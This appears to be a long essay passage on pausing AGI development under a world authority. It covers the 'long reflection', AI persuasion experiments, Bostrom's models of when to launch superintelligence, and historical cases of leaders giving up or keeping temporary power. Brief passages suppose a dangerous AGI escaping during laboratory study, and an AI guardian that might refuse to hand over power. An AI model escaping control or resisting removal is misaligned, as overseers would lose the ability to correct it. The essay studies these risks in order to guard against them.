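Nobody has a good explanation of how humanity made moral progress in the past. A commenter on Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) suggests that ideas spread gradually through a network of people who had different blind spots and could point out each other's errors. If that is right, a period of deliberation needs people who disagree and can win others over. Protecting a few dissenters' right to speak would not be enough if they could never persuade anyone.

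Censorship would obviously violate this requirement, and having everyone consult the same few AI models would violate it more subtly. The same commenter worries about a network dominated by a few extremely prolific participants whose opinions hardly vary. An observer could check whether unpopular views ever gain supporters and whether people can leave a community whose values they have come to reject. If opinion on every contested question moves only towards the authorities' position, something is probably wrong.

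Variety also has to include ways of living, since the flaws in some ideas show up only when people try them. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critique on the EA Forum, points out that only some contests between societies would be welcome during the long reflection. Migration from one society to another would count as some evidence that the second is better for the migrants, but higher fertility, faster growth and military strength would not. That is defensible, because a society can win a war without being good to live in. But somebody has to decide which victories count as evidence, and whoever decides will have a great deal of influence over the result.

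### Protection from manipulation

If someone can talk people into almost anything, the fact that people eventually agree is weak evidence of what they want. Christiano admits that persuasion is a weak spot in his scheme, because people can mislead each other in the same conversations through which they learn from each other. Each side would also have a reason to get smarter quickly to out-argue the other, which would bring back the race.

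*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how persuasive AI already is. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. They compared each shift in opinion with that of a control group, who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

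| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Compared only with the AI in the same experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it.

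The AI did lose its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to messages of about 50 words, sent after about 90 seconds. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words at a time, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. The total number of claims predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were false.

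In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 from the first three experiments re-rated their policies, five to ten months after the conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations either. A single conversation with an AI therefore changes most people's views only briefly. But people might talk to AI every day during a period of deliberation, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations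 add up. The participants were also volunteers talking to strangers, so people who avoid such conversations, or who hear the other side from a trusted friend, may be harder to persuade.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a 2026 review and study of AI manipulation, describes conflicting evidence about whether tailoring messages to the individual makes AI more persuasive, and stronger evidence that including more facts does. This suggests that a ban on psychological profiling would be a weak protection. A limit on how much an AI can write, and how fast, looks more promising, but people would also get fewer true facts. It also wouldn't restrict how many people an AI can reach, because even a slow AI can talk to a billion people at once.

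Researchers could repeat such experiments with false claims to check how well people are protected. If an AI moves people towards a false conclusion as easily as towards the true one, public opinion during the period is still a poor guide to what people would think on reflection.

### Whether more thinking would help

Dai thinks that giving people more time wouldn't address the main problem. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai writes that "humans aren't safe" as builders or overseers of powerful AI. Dai argues that people are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy and don't realise it, that much of their morality is a contest for status, and that flattery or a plausible theory can easily mislead them. Dai cites the cryptocurrency company FTX and the early years of MIRI as cases where people tried to do as much good as possible while badly overrating their own judgement.

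Dai had earlier compared human values to a machine-learning system, which can work well on data like its training data and fail wildly on anything else. Human values may make sense only in a small range of familiar situations. Someone asked to choose between kinds of digital mind, or to plan for a galaxy, would be far outside that range. An AI safety researcher objected that people can use explicit reasoning to notice when an intuition is wrong, and that such reasoning has worked well far from the conditions in which humans evolved. Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that this often protects people from other people. But both can be wrong in the same direction, and Dai doubted that the check would hold against much more powerful persuasion. The 2026 experiments make that doubt more reasonable, although a 13-point shift that mostly fades is far from a loss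 of judgement.

A deeper difficulty is that the result of reflection may depend on how people go about it. One of Dai's readers notes that someone who sets out to learn everything must learn it in some order, and what they learn first affects how they see the rest. The reader compares reflection to factorising an enormous number. After a century of work you might find only the factors 2 and 7, miss another that a stranger could have told you, and then be convinced by a hypnotist that the answer is 2 × 2. Another reader replied that the number has a true factorisation whatever method you use, while a person's values may be nothing more than what good reflection would produce. If so, there is no separate right answer for good reflection to miss. People would still have to say which kinds of reflection are good, and most would exclude the hypnotist.

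Better means of reasoning are therefore a separate requirement. A deadline would violate this requirement, and so would letting people make their own beliefs impossible to correct. Dai gives the example of someone who wants to modify their mind to be 100% certain that God exists. They can't do this today, and after more thought they may be glad that they couldn't.

One test would be to let several communities work on the same questions separately, with different books and advisers, and compare their answers. Agreement would be reassuring, because they are unlikely to have all made the same accidental mistake. MacAskill says that if well-informed people with vast amounts of time failed to converge, he would become more suspicious of the idea that there is a moral truth to find. But Christiano points out that when the separated communities meet again, each may suspect that the others have become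 hostile.

Ord agreed with Dai and said he sees repairing these flaws as part of the long reflection. He would continue the messy process of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society that has improved morality over thousands of years, and he is cautious about formalising it because a formal process could get stuck. Dai still disputes the order of Ord's phases. He thinks humanity can reach existential security only once the flaws are largely corrected, because until then people may drift into bad values or end the process early out of overconfidence. On that view, even a world without AGI projects could be in great danger from the conclusions people reach.

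### Decisions and the power of the guardian

Deliberation has to end in decisions that the losers accept. Christiano argues that the parties should agree on a procedure for making those decisions early, while they don't know which of them will be stronger, because each then wants a rule that treats the weaker side with respect. Once one party is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to agree. Founding a world authority settles who is ahead, so the best time to agree on the procedure is before the authority exists.

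The procedure also has to be neither too easy nor too hard to satisfy. Suppose that 20 blocs of countries vote on a proposal, and that each bloc independently has a 90% chance of approving a good one and a 50% chance of approving a bad one.

| Votes needed | Chance that a good proposal passes | Chance that a bad proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 12% | about 1 in a million |
| 15 of 20 | 99% | 2% |
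| 11 of 20 | almost 100% | 41% |

The numbers are invented, and real blocs would influence each other, but the example shows why one threshold won't suit every decision. Unanimity would stop nearly everything, including good proposals. Fifteen votes would be reasonable for a policy that the blocs could repeal, but a 2% chance of error is high for an irreversible step, especially if its supporters could keep proposing it. The clearest sign that a procedure works is that a powerful party has lost a vote it cared about and complied.

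MacAskill has also suggested avoiding a single decision. People could divide the universe into ten billion shares, one for each person, and trade. He thinks this would turn out fairly well, but if there is a correct moral view, many people might miss it and waste their shares. The division would also have to be enforceable far into the future.

Finally, whoever keeps the peace must not control the outcome. Nate Soares thinks a group that won control through a pivotal act should leave the lasting decisions to others, but the group would still hold the weapons while those others deliberated. It would violate this requirement if it chose the participants, picked their AI advisers or declared an emergency whenever the debate went against it. Good intentions are not evidence that the group would restrain itself, but having obeyed a court or assembly that ruled against it on something important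 would be. How to make the group obey such a body's final order to step down is a separate problem.

### Hanson's attack on the long reflection

The economist Robin Hanson thinks a long period of deliberation would be a mistake. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), he starts from the fact that ordinary life is full of irreversible change. Many small local choices push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse, even if nobody decided on them.

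Avoiding irreversible change for centuries would require controlling far more than a few dangerous technologies. Hanson says this would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear wars, asteroid strikes or pandemics, enough to deserve the name "world government". If he is right, Ord's long reflection would need more than a minimum of binding rules.

Hanson then argues that the freeze would itself transform society. People who had grown up in a static world of discussion would come to see it as proper and even ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, any small group could prolong it, perhaps forever. He allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. He guesses that supporters of the idea don't talk to social scientists enough.

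Hanson builds on Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. Stocker expects the period would need authoritarian institutions to stop people from acting in their own interest, and doubts that anyone can solve moral philosophy in a vacuum. He also asks why people who had managed to philosophise together for 10,000 years would want to stop.

On the EA Forum, the first commenter on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* says that the alternatives to a long reflection are worse: destruction by AGI, or an economy of copied human minds in which competition removes most of what people now value. Hanson, who wrote *The Age of Em* about such an economy, answers that he would prefer it to an eternal long reflection, and that it would contain more of what he values than today's world does. The disagreement is partly about values, so the commenter's argument won't persuade anyone who shares Hanson's.

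The same commenter points out that most human societies changed very slowly before the Industrial Revolution, so people may tolerate a static world better than Hanson thinks. That makes a period of deliberation look more achievable, but it also supports Hanson's prediction that people would get used to it and never leave.

Another commenter thinks the long reflection could allow changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as they are reversible in principle and the world keeps a core of truth-seeking. Hanson replies that hardly anything short of extinction is irreversible if you ignore how hard it is to reverse. He is right that the difficulty matters, but that doesn't mean people must prevent every change that is hard to reverse, because some rule out far more than others. A world language would be hard to undo, but its speakers could still change their minds about morality, whereas an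 unstoppable machine with fixed goals would take that ability away.

The most effective reply is to propose a more limited pause. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay by a writer at Forethought, reports Ord as saying he never intended to freeze progress for a thousand years. One EA Forum commenter imagines a moratorium of some decades on the most powerful AI, during which medicine and the fight against poverty continue. Hanson himself allows a similar, limited slowing. His charge of world government is much weaker against this proposal, because the authority would police one technology instead of all social change. But his first premise still applies, because customs, economies and weaker AI systems would keep changing throughout the moratorium, so the people who made the final decision would not have the values of those who began it.

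*For A Deep Reflection* suggests that once AI can automate thinking, it might do more in a few years than people could do in a thousand. MacAskill likewise says that the process may not take much calendar time if superintelligence does the thinking. But a guardian that exists to prevent AGI also prevents this shortcut. A commenter on the essay doubts that current kinds of AI could do such work in any case, and adds that long chains of reasoning accumulate errors unless people check them against the world. The same is true of human deliberation, which is one more reason to allow experiments in living.

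### What a singleton with a limited AI would help and endanger

A world authority that used an AI system short of AGI would make some of the seven requirements easier to meet and put others at risk, often with the same tools.

| Requirement | How the authority could help | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Low catastrophic risk | Find secret laboratories and stop wars | Expose the whole world to one coup or one hacked system |
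| No irreversible commitments | Block a state or company from acting alone | Become impossible to remove |
| Dissent and many live views | Protect minorities from violent neighbours | Use its surveillance to find critics |
| Protection from manipulation | Limit how fast and how widely AI can argue | Decide what the permitted AI argues for |
| Better means of reasoning | Remove the pressure of a race | Ban stronger AI that might have helped, and spread one adviser's mistakes |
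| An agreed way to decide | Enforce decisions on the losers | Ignore decisions that it loses |
| Limits on the guardian | Open its AI's records to auditors | Face no outside power that could enforce the limits |

A limited system helps most with the first two requirements, which involve stopping particular acts. Recognising a computing centre or an unusual order of laboratory equipment doesn't require a theory of the good life. The other requirements mostly demand restraint from the authority itself, which a more capable detector doesn't produce. A program that finds the organisers of a secret AI project can also find the organisers of a protest, and Chinese police already use facial recognition to dampen unrest. People who know they may be watched might also keep unpopular opinions to themselves, even if no law requires it.

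Manipulation may be the most serious danger. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could shift power to its suppliers, because they can decide which positions their models argue for. They add that giving users equal access wouldn't prevent this. If a world authority licensed every powerful model, the guardian would be the supplier or would control it. The guardian could then persuade the public that it should stay, without censoring anyone. To prevent this, independent groups would need to run their own models and compare the models' statements about the authority.

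Dai's hope for moral progress depends on not giving "anyone or anything the power to permanently derail such progress". A singleton in the full sense, able to defeat every threat to its supremacy, would have that power even if it never used it. An authority that could enforce a ban on AGI but could not control courts, schools or the press would come closer to meeting Dai's condition, and it would be a singleton only in the loose sense, if at all.

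During the period, people could use AI for forecasting and coordination without putting an AI in charge. Forecasting would help them judge which steps are hard to reverse and where the next danger lies. It is also unusually easy to check. If a system gives a 70% chance to each of a thousand events, about 700 should happen. A narrow system could meet that standard for next year's pandemics or chip sales. That record would be much less informative about its forecasts for a decision whose effects last for centuries, because nobody could score those until long after the decision.

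To help parties coordinate, an AI could draft compromises and look for agreements that every party prefers to the present arrangement. Its proposals would need a check that doesn't depend on how convincing they sound, such as a separate adviser for each party and a delay before any vote. Neither kind of tool answers moral questions, and moral advice has no equivalent of counting to 700. In his 2018 interviews, MacAskill proposed that AI supply arguments while people judge what is right and hand over decisions only gradually, if at all. Dai thinks that the worst human flaws would be hard to fix even with AI assistance.

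A short moratorium could work without these tools, since states have negotiated arms treaties without them. The tools would be more necessary over a longer period, because the authority would have to anticipate technologies that its founders never considered.

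## How long the period should last and how it would end

Proposals for a pause range from about a year to thousands of years, largely because they have different aims. Amodei (2026) proposed the shortest in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He believes "an extra year or two" before models become critically dangerous would greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to advance alignment. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists the other work he has in mind: better-run operations, better testing, and interpretability research, which tries to find out what happens inside a model. He also wants more time for public deliberation, but he doesn't expect it to settle which future humanity wants.

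Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what can go wrong.

Amodei wants to slow development, not stop it. In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". It proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half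 to five months. So the waiting period alone would not produce the extra year or two.

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects the slowdown to need an international agreement. The two men disagree less than they seem to about what a year or two could do. That much time might halve the risk, which would be a great reduction but would not make the risk very small. MIRI's draft treaty, which requires high confidence, has no end date and might last for decades.

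Goertzel gives his Nanny 200 years because he wants people to learn what kinds of Singularity are possible as well as how to bring one about safely. Nothing in his argument favours 200 years over 50 or 500. The longest periods under discussion are for the long reflection, whose critics consider 1,000 or 10,000 years, though Ord says he never meant to freeze progress for a thousand. Nobody can work out the right length from the size of the task, because nobody knows how long moral philosophy will take.

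### Two ways to count the cost of delay

Bostrom (2003) argued in *Astronomical Waste* that each year of delay in developing advanced technology loses a vast number of happy lives that the accessible universe could have supported. He nevertheless concluded that standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should maximise the chance that humanity eventually colonises space rather than the speed at which it does so.

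If the opportunity lasts a billion years and each year of delay wastes a billionth of it, lowering the risk of losing everything by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay. A 200-year pause would make up for the lost time if it lowered that risk by 0.00002 percentage points.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, arrives at far shorter waits because he counts only the interests of people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, or about 124 million in two years, so many people alive today would die during a long pause. In his count, the happy lives of people born later don't make up for those deaths. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

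His model starts from an average of 40 more years of life without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Suppose the only choice is between launching now and never launching. If *x* is the chance of failure, launching increases expected lifespan when

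(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. This startling figure depends on the medicine. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

A real decision-maker could also wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let *p*₀ be the risk of launching today, *m*₀ = 1/40 the present yearly death rate, and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 the rate after a success. If safety work cuts the risk by a fraction *g* each year, and *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the best time to wait is

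*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if that comes out negative. The formula gives these waits:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

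A long wait makes sense only if the risk is high and safety research is slow but still useful. If the research is very slow, waiting usually gains too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

Bostrom then varies the assumptions. Caring less about the distant future makes the best wait longer, unless life after a success would be much better than life now, in which case it makes the wait shorter. Aversion to risk lengthens the wait somewhat. Giving priority to the worst off shortens it, because the old and the sick have less time to wait and the poor have less to lose. Most of the waits remain modest.

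The two papers differ greatly on how long a delay is justified to make AI safer. In the 2026 model, when AI risk is 20%, lowering it by one percentage point adds 14 years of expected life per person, while waiting a year takes away 27. That reduction therefore justifies a delay of about six months, compared with ten million years in the utilitarian example.

Neither paper refutes the other. Bostrom left the interests of future generations for later work, and he says his 2026 model doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The model leaves out much of what living people want. Many would give up some of their own expected lifespan to make it more likely that their grandchildren grow up, or that humanity still exists in 500 years. Anyone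 who gives real weight to both their own generation and later ones should accept a longer wait than the model suggests, though not necessarily one of many centuries.

### When a pause is most useful

A later version of Bostrom's model raises a more specific problem for a guardian that prevents AGI, which is that safety researchers could study only AGI's predecessors. Once they have the real system, Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, and then diminishing returns. In the model, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. In many cases, it is even best to speed up the work that leads to AGI.

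A guardian that kept the world's AI below AGI would prolong the period in which safety research is harder and prevent the one in which he thinks it would be easiest.

However, the burst of progress is an assumption, and the model includes the risk of catastrophe only at launch. A dangerous AGI might escape while researchers are studying it. The intrusions of summer 2026 happened during tests, before any decision to release the AI models involved. If AGI is likely to be dangerous in the laboratory, a pause before anyone builds it is worth much more than this model implies.

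Medicine could also reduce the number of deaths during a long pause. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that cuts age-related decline by 90% within five years. People could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with the same risk of death as a wait of less than ten years today. Goertzel relies on something similar when he says people wouldn't die during the wait. A guardian with more limited AI might speed up medical research too, but new treatments would still need trials, and most people who are old today would probably die before one reached them.

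### The danger that remains during the pause

Preventing AGI doesn't prevent nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and the guardian could miss a secret AGI project. Even a small yearly risk of an existential catastrophe adds up over a long pause. If the risk is constant, these are the chances of getting through:

| Yearly risk of catastrophe | 2 years | 30 years | 200 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
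| 0.01% | 99.98% | 99.7% | 98% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 97% | 82% | 37% |
| 1% | 98% | 74% | 13% | 0.004% |

If the risk of catastrophe were 0.1% a year, Goertzel's 200-year period would carry an 18% chance of one. At 1% a year, humanity would probably not survive to use what it had learned. A long pause is therefore safe only if the annual risk stays very low throughout.

Suppose launching a superintelligence today has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, a pause would lower this to 5%, and a successful launch ends the other dangers humanity faces. Without the pause, humanity has an 80% chance of a good outcome. With the pause, its chance is 95% multiplied by the chance of surviving the pause, so the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of surviving it is above 84%. If the other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, the pause can last about 170 years before it does more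 harm than good, but if the yearly risk is 1%, it can last only about 17 years.

Unlike the 2026 model, this calculation doesn't count individual deaths. It sets a limit on delay even for someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival, for whom *Astronomical Waste* might seem to justify any delay. On that view, delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the total risk.

Binder (2021) weighed the same two dangers in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. In this model, waiting should end once another year of safety work raises the chance of success by no more than the background danger lowers it. If the AI risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting should end when that risk reaches about 1% with a background risk of 0.1% a year, or about 9% with a background risk of 1% a year. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent.

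A more dangerous pause should therefore end sooner, even though AI would be less safe at that point. But whoever decided when to end it would have to estimate both risks, and an authority that wanted to stay in power could exaggerate the danger of AI and play down the danger of its own rule.

### Deciding that it is over

A pause under a world authority could end in two ways. The ban on AGI could end while the authority remains, or the authority could dissolve and a treaty could keep the ban in place. Most proposals discuss only one.

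Goertzel would have the Nanny hand over power on a set date, after 200 years. If the hard problems remain unsolved by then, he suggests starting it again for another couple of hundred years, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for handing over power, so the arrangement isn't reliably temporary. If people solve the problems after only 20 years, he would have them wait the other 180, since life under the Nanny should be pleasant and "a little patience is a virtue". That wait would serve no purpose, and if the yearly risk of catastrophe were 0.1%, it would add a 16% chance of one.

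Ending the pause when a condition is met avoids that waste. Amodei favours a system of checkpoints over an open-ended pause, according to NDTV Profit. Once a model reached a set level of capability, its developer would have to produce evidence of particular safety properties before going further. MIRI's conditions for lifting its ban work in much the same way. But somebody has to judge the evidence, and Lifland thinks disputes over such judgements are unavoidable in the present state of risk assessment. He would still rather have a government make the judgements than trust the companies. Tests of this kind also could not show that humanity had finished working out what it wants.

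The people in charge might put off the decision without any bad motive. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water every time. Whenever the date for launching superintelligence arrived, they might decide "not today". Even consistent people could do this as a group. If the decision-makers are always healthy and middle-aged, each generation may prefer to wait a few more decades and leave the risk to the next. He thinks competition would normally prevent endless delay, but he worries about an international body with broad discretion over timing, or a single dominant actor, which a singleton would be.

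People with great power may also be bad judges of whether others have thought enough. In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill argues that someone with total power is less likely to reflect well, partly because good reflection tends to come from dealing with other people. He would rather lock in a process than an outcome, as the American Constitutional Convention did. For a guardian, this would mean that before creating it, its founders chose a separate body to declare the pause over and gave that body its own advisers and its own access to the evidence.

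### To whom power would pass

Goertzel's Nanny has to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. This brings back the problem the pause was supposed to solve. Somebody must know that the new AI has the right goals and will keep them when nobody can overrule it. The Nanny is a poor judge of this because its successor would be more intelligent.

A fixed end date makes the plan riskier. If researchers haven't solved alignment after 200 years, the Nanny must either hand the world to an unsafe superintelligence on schedule or stay in power and decide for itself when its rule ends. Two centuries of safety research might well improve the odds, but the pause only postpones the most dangerous step, and success depends on what people learn in the meantime.

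Human rulers with a limited AI would probably end the ban by letting one closely supervised project build a superintelligence. They would be tempted to make it loyal to themselves, since whoever controlled the project could keep power permanently that way.

The authority could also return its powers to the states that had held them. That is the easiest handover to reverse, but the race would start again unless the pause had left behind a treaty, good inspectors or a safe way to build AGI. The new race could be more dangerous than the original. Bostrom warns that hardware and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. Even if a research ban held algorithmic progress to a factor of 1.3 a year, training a given AI after 30 years would take about 1/2,600 as much computation. The authority should therefore raise the limits in steps, with enough time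 between them to see the effects of each.

### What people have done with temporary power

For about three centuries, the Roman Republic appointed dictators to deal with emergencies, usually a particular war, for at most six months. According to Roman tradition, Cincinnatus gave up the office after about two weeks in 458 BC, and his successors nearly always left on time too. The Senate and the other magistrates stayed in place during a dictatorship, the soldiers were citizens who expected to go home, and the dictator had to live among powerful rivals afterwards.

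Sulla revived the dictatorship in 82 BC, after it had been vacant for more than a century. He had just won a civil war with an army loyal to him, and his term had no time limit. He killed many of his opponents, rewrote the constitution and then resigned within about three years. So a ruler whom nobody can remove sometimes leaves. But Sulla had also shown that a general could take the office by force and hold it as long as he liked. Julius Caesar became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life in 44 BC, and his enemies could remove him only by killing him.

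The early Roman dictators had strong reasons to obey the limit on their term, but those reasons disappeared once a dictator, like Sulla, had no serious military rival. A world authority would have no such rival from the start.

Modern emergency powers are also risky. Lührmann and Rooney (2021), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The crises that lead governments to declare emergencies can also weaken democracy directly, so this doesn't prove that emergency powers cause the erosion. But a guardian would also take power in a crisis, so both explanations would apply to it.

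Term limits are a closer comparison, because they require a leader to leave on a known date. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg et al., 2020) examined presidents around the world since 2000. About a third of those who reached the end of their permitted time tried to stay, and outside the strongest democracies about half did. None simply ignored the constitution. Most tried to amend it, while others asked friendly courts to reinterpret it, delayed elections or installed a loyal successor. Many attempts failed, usually because of broad popular resistance, and courts seldom stopped them.

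Most presidents in the study did leave, which is some reason for hope. But they faced opposition parties, foreign governments and often an army that might not support them, and they could expect a safe retirement. The leaders of a world authority would have fewer checks and more to lose. They could claim, and some would sincerely believe, that human survival depended on their staying.

### Ways to make the ending hold

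A fixed expiry date is the simplest remedy. It gives everyone the same day to object, so the authority can't extend its rule unnoticed. But it is useful only if someone other than the authority decides on renewal. Under a US law of 1976, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and successive presidents renewed it for more than four decades.

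That suggests dividing the keys. The guardian's computers could run only with fresh codes from several independent keyholders, such as groups of states, and would stop working if the keyholders withheld the codes. Suppose there are nine keyholders, any five can renew the guardian's powers, and the authority has a 20% chance of secretly controlling each keyholder. The chance that it controls at least five is only about 2%. But if the powers need renewal every five years for 200 years, with new keyholders each time, the chance that it controls at least five in one or more of the 40 renewals is about 55%. In a 30-year pause with six renewals, the chance is about 11%, which is another argument for a short pause.

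Real keyholders wouldn't be independent of each other, because an authority that could watch everyone might find something to threaten each of them with. It could also use the chip factories it controls to build computers that didn't need the codes. The keys would work best if the authority couldn't replace its equipment quickly and other people would notice if it tried.

The default when keyholders disagree matters as much as the number of keys. If they must vote to end the guardian's rule, a deadlock keeps it in power, but if they must vote to continue it, a deadlock could remove all protection when secret projects are ready to start. It would be safer to treat the guardian's powers separately. Surveillance of individuals and command of the police could lapse unless the keyholders renewed them, while a treaty kept the limits on large computing clusters in force.

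A ruler's promise to leave is usually believable because outsiders can enforce it, but a singleton has no outsiders strong enough to do so. If a group of states could force the authority to go, it would not be a singleton in Bostrom's strict sense. The founders could choose to create a weaker authority by leaving states their armies and some control over the supply of chips. But states strong enough to remove an authority that overstays could also remove it while it is still doing its job, and one of them may want to do that so it can build AGI. Requiring a large majority of states to act together would reduce that danger, though a superpower might not wait for the others.

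The type of AI affects whether people can believe an authority's promise to step down. An AGI with the right goals might keep that promise more reliably than any person, because it wouldn't enjoy power or fear prison. If its goals were wrong, though, nobody could make it leave. With a system short of AGI, human rulers would decide whether to step down, and they are more likely to cling to office than an AGI with the right goals. But they would still need soldiers, engineers and officials, who could refuse to serve after the expiry date. An authority meant to be temporary should therefore avoid automating those jobs, even where it could, and should teach the people who do them that their duty ends on that day.

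## One world authority or many independent powers

A world authority that might never step down is worth creating only if a world without one would be worse. Bostrom thinks it could be, because a single authority could solve some problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. Arms races can end in catastrophic wars, and they waste resources even when no war follows. A race to colonise space could use up much of what the colonists were competing for. One state or small group might gain a decisive lead and take most of the world's wealth. Competition could also gradually favour ways of life that hardly anyone wants, which a single authority could prevent by changing what competition rewards.

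States could sign treaties about weapons and space, but the gradual effects of competition are harder to negotiate over because they can build up without anyone doing anything alarming.

### Could competition settle the future?

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the spread of farming as a historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same area of land, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, most hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die out. Nobody with Stone Age technology could have made this choice for humanity as a whole.

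Future competition might change what the competitors are like. Assadi imagines an economy run by digital minds that can copy and modify themselves. The minds that worked hardest and cared about little else would multiply. In an extreme case he takes from Bostrom, they lose conscious experience because it doesn't help them compete. Space colonists might likewise evolve into agents that want only to reproduce and claim more space.

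Such futures seem unlikely today because countries survive despite doing many things that put them at a disadvantage. For instance, many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi thinks two unusual conditions, which may not last, make this possible. People are far richer than they need to be to survive, and technology changes too fast for competition to weed out practices that suit the current technology badly.

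He describes three safeguards. A world government could ban practices that help in competition but that nobody wants. Independent actors could also coordinate without a government, as the fishers of Alanya in Turkey did in the 1970s. They drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved one spot along each day, and checked on each other. Finally, defence could become so much stronger than attack that a society could ignore its rivals. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life because farmers didn't yet have ships that could reach them.

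If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these safeguards, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

where each probability assumes that the safeguards before it are missing. Assadi doesn't argue for particular figures. If each safeguard has an even chance of appearing, the result is 12.5%. If each has an 80% chance, it is 0.8%. So a person can dismiss the danger without being nearly certain of any one safeguard, but only by being fairly confident of all three.

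The formula depends on the assumption that unrestrained competition always wins in the end. It also doesn't show that the result would be bad. Assadi leaves that question open, and points out that competition produced much of today's world, which still contains many good things.

The argument is a bigger problem for a temporary guardian than for a permanent one. Assadi notes that even a world government that lasted a million years before breaking up would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time left to life on Earth. A guardian that ruled for 30 years would only postpone the competition, unless people used the time to build lasting coordination or better defences.

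### If someone learns to steer

In *On the emergence of history's reins* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D consider the opposite possibility, that deliberate choice permanently replaces competition. They describe physics, biological evolution and early culture as blind forces, each of which gave rise to the next. People plan well only on small and medium scales. They can run a mass vaccination campaign, for example, but can't decide what international politics will look like in fifty years.

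Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D use the term "Choice Transition" for the point when deliberate steering becomes strong enough to control which new forces gain influence. They expect this to happen if a powerful enough agent or coalition understands how new forces emerge, cares about the long term, and can coordinate to get what it wants. They think someone will very likely meet these conditions eventually, and that AI may make this happen sooner by improving foresight and coordination.

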